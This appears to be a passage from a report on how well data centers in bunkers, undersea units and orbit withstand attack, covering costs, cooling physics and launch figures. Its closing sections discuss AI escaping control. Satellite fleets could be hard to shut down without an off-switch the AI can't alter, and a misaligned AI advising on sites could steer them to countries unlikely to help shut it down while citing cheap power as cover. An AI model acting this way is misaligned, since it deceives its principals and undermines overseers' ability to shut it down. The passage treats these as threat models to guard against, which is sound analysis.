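The delay could be the bigger drawback. If a bunker takes three and a half years to build and a surface site takes two, the owner of the bunker gives up a year and a half of computing. Three attacks that each stopped the whole surface site for six months would cause the same loss. An owner in Texas would hardly expect three such attacks, but an owner whose site is within range of Iran might.

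Reusing an old bunker can cost less per square foot than the average new surface building. Survival Condo priced a 54,000-square-foot bunker at $45 million, or about $830 per square foot. Companies in the United States, China and Europe have put data centers in disused mines, caves and Cold War bunkers. But these spaces are too small for the largest AI campuses, and *Inside the World of Underground Data Bunkers* (Miller, 2026) calls the business a specialized niche.

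Rock also can't protect the outdoor cooling equipment or the power lines, so an attack on the surface could shut down the chips without damaging them. The owner would still be better off than one who had lost the chips, provided it had spare coolers and transformers. If repairs took two months instead of six, the loss would fall from 50% of a year's computing to 17%. Officials in the Emirates are considering mountain sites only for the most sensitive data, such as the military's.

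### Undersea units

Microsoft sank a sealed container of 864 servers off Scotland's Orkney Islands in 2018 and raised it two years later. The company reported that the servers failed one-eighth as often as similar ones on land, perhaps because the container was filled with dry nitrogen and had no people inside. Microsoft said in 2024 that it no longer had any undersea data centers.

Chinese companies have gone further, with commercial units off the island of Hainan and a project near Shanghai planned at 24 megawatts. Chinese reports in 2025 put the Shanghai project's cost at 1.6 billion yuan, or about $9 million per megawatt, close to the $11 million per megawatt for a building in Virginia. But a one-gigawatt campus would need more than 40 projects of that size.

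Seawater cools the servers and hides them from drones. The units still depend on cables to the shore for power and data, and replacing a part requires a ship. For an AI cut off from human repair workers, the low failure rate might be the main benefit. In the earlier example, 14% of a cluster's servers were out of service after a year without repairs. At an eighth of that failure rate, about 2% would be.

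### Computing in orbit

Companies have filed plans for far more computing in space than they have launched.

| Company | In orbit | Planned |
|---|---|---|
| Starcloud | One satellite with a single Nvidia H100 chip, launched in November 2025 | A second satellite with several chips, due in October 2026, and a network of 88,000 |
| Axiom Space | Small computing units that use kilowatts | |
| Google | | Two test satellites by early 2027 |
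| Blue Origin | | 51,600 satellites |
| SpaceX | | Up to a million satellites |

Fierce Network's *Space data centers* describes Starcloud's first satellite, which has run a Google model and trained a very small one. Fortune (2026) reports SpaceX's request to the US communications regulator. Introl's *The Orbital Data Center Race* (2026) describes Starcloud's plans, and SoftwareSeni's *SpaceX and the Million-Satellite FCC Filing* is the source for the other entries.

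Satellites can get plenty of sunlight, but cooling is harder than on Earth because there is no air or water to carry the heat away. A satellite can only radiate heat, at a rate of

P = εσAT⁴

where A is the radiating area, T is its temperature above absolute zero, ε is how well the surface radiates (at most 1), and σ is a physical constant. At 60°C, with ε at 0.9, a panel that radiates from both sides sheds about 1,250 watts per square meter. One 100-kilowatt rack would need about 80 square meters of panel, and a gigawatt would need 0.8 square kilometers. Heat from the sun and Earth would push these figures up.

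Launch is the next obstacle. SpaceX assumes 100 kilowatts of computing per tonne, so a gigawatt would weigh 10,000 tonnes. Launching that much would take roughly 600 flights of its Falcon 9 rocket, which flew about 165 times in 2025. SpaceX and Starcloud are both counting on SpaceX's much larger Starship. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, was preparing to sell shares in the company when he predicted that space would be the cheapest place for AI computing within two to three years.

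SpaceX says its satellites would need minimal maintenance and last five years, according to Introl. The owner would replace satellites instead of repairing them. A fleet of a million would need 200,000 replacements a year, or about 550 a day. If people refused to build or launch them, an AI running on the fleet would lose about a fifth of its computing power each year.

The United States, Russia, China and India have each destroyed one of their own satellites in a test. Attacking a fleet of a million satellites that way would be hopeless, since disabling 30% of them would take 300,000 successful shots. Weapons that affect a wide area would be more effective. Radiation from a 1962 American nuclear test in space disabled several satellites over the following months. But such an attack would also ruin satellites that people depend on, and debris from collisions could make some orbits unusable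 for years.

Data centers in orbit could also be harder for authorized people to shut down than those anywhere else. On the ground, officials can cut the power or enter the building. A satellite makes its own power, so its owner can switch it off only by sending a command that it carries out. The single chips now in orbit don't pose this problem, but a large fleet would need an off-switch that the AI running on it couldn't change.

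### Has AI chosen a safer site?

No published project shows AI choosing or designing a site that withstands attack better than one planned by people. In the closest work, which is still research, two of the New York University researchers have Microsoft fellowships to develop AI simulations that would help utilities and regulators decide where data centers should go, but the fellowship announcement doesn't mention attacks.

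AI could plausibly help choose sites by comparing thousands of combinations of plots, cable routes and building layouts, simulating attacks on each, and picking the one with the lowest expected loss of compute-time for a given budget. It might detect that two sites in different counties depend on the same substation. A fair test would give an AI and a team of engineers the same budget and list of available plots, then have a separate team attack both designs in a simulation.

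A misaligned AI that advised on data center locations could recommend countries whose governments were unlikely to help shut it down, and could plausibly cite cheap power as the reason. Even a very good plan would take years to carry out, because the owner would still need land, a grid connection and permission. Outsiders could watch the construction but might not understand why the AI had chosen that place.
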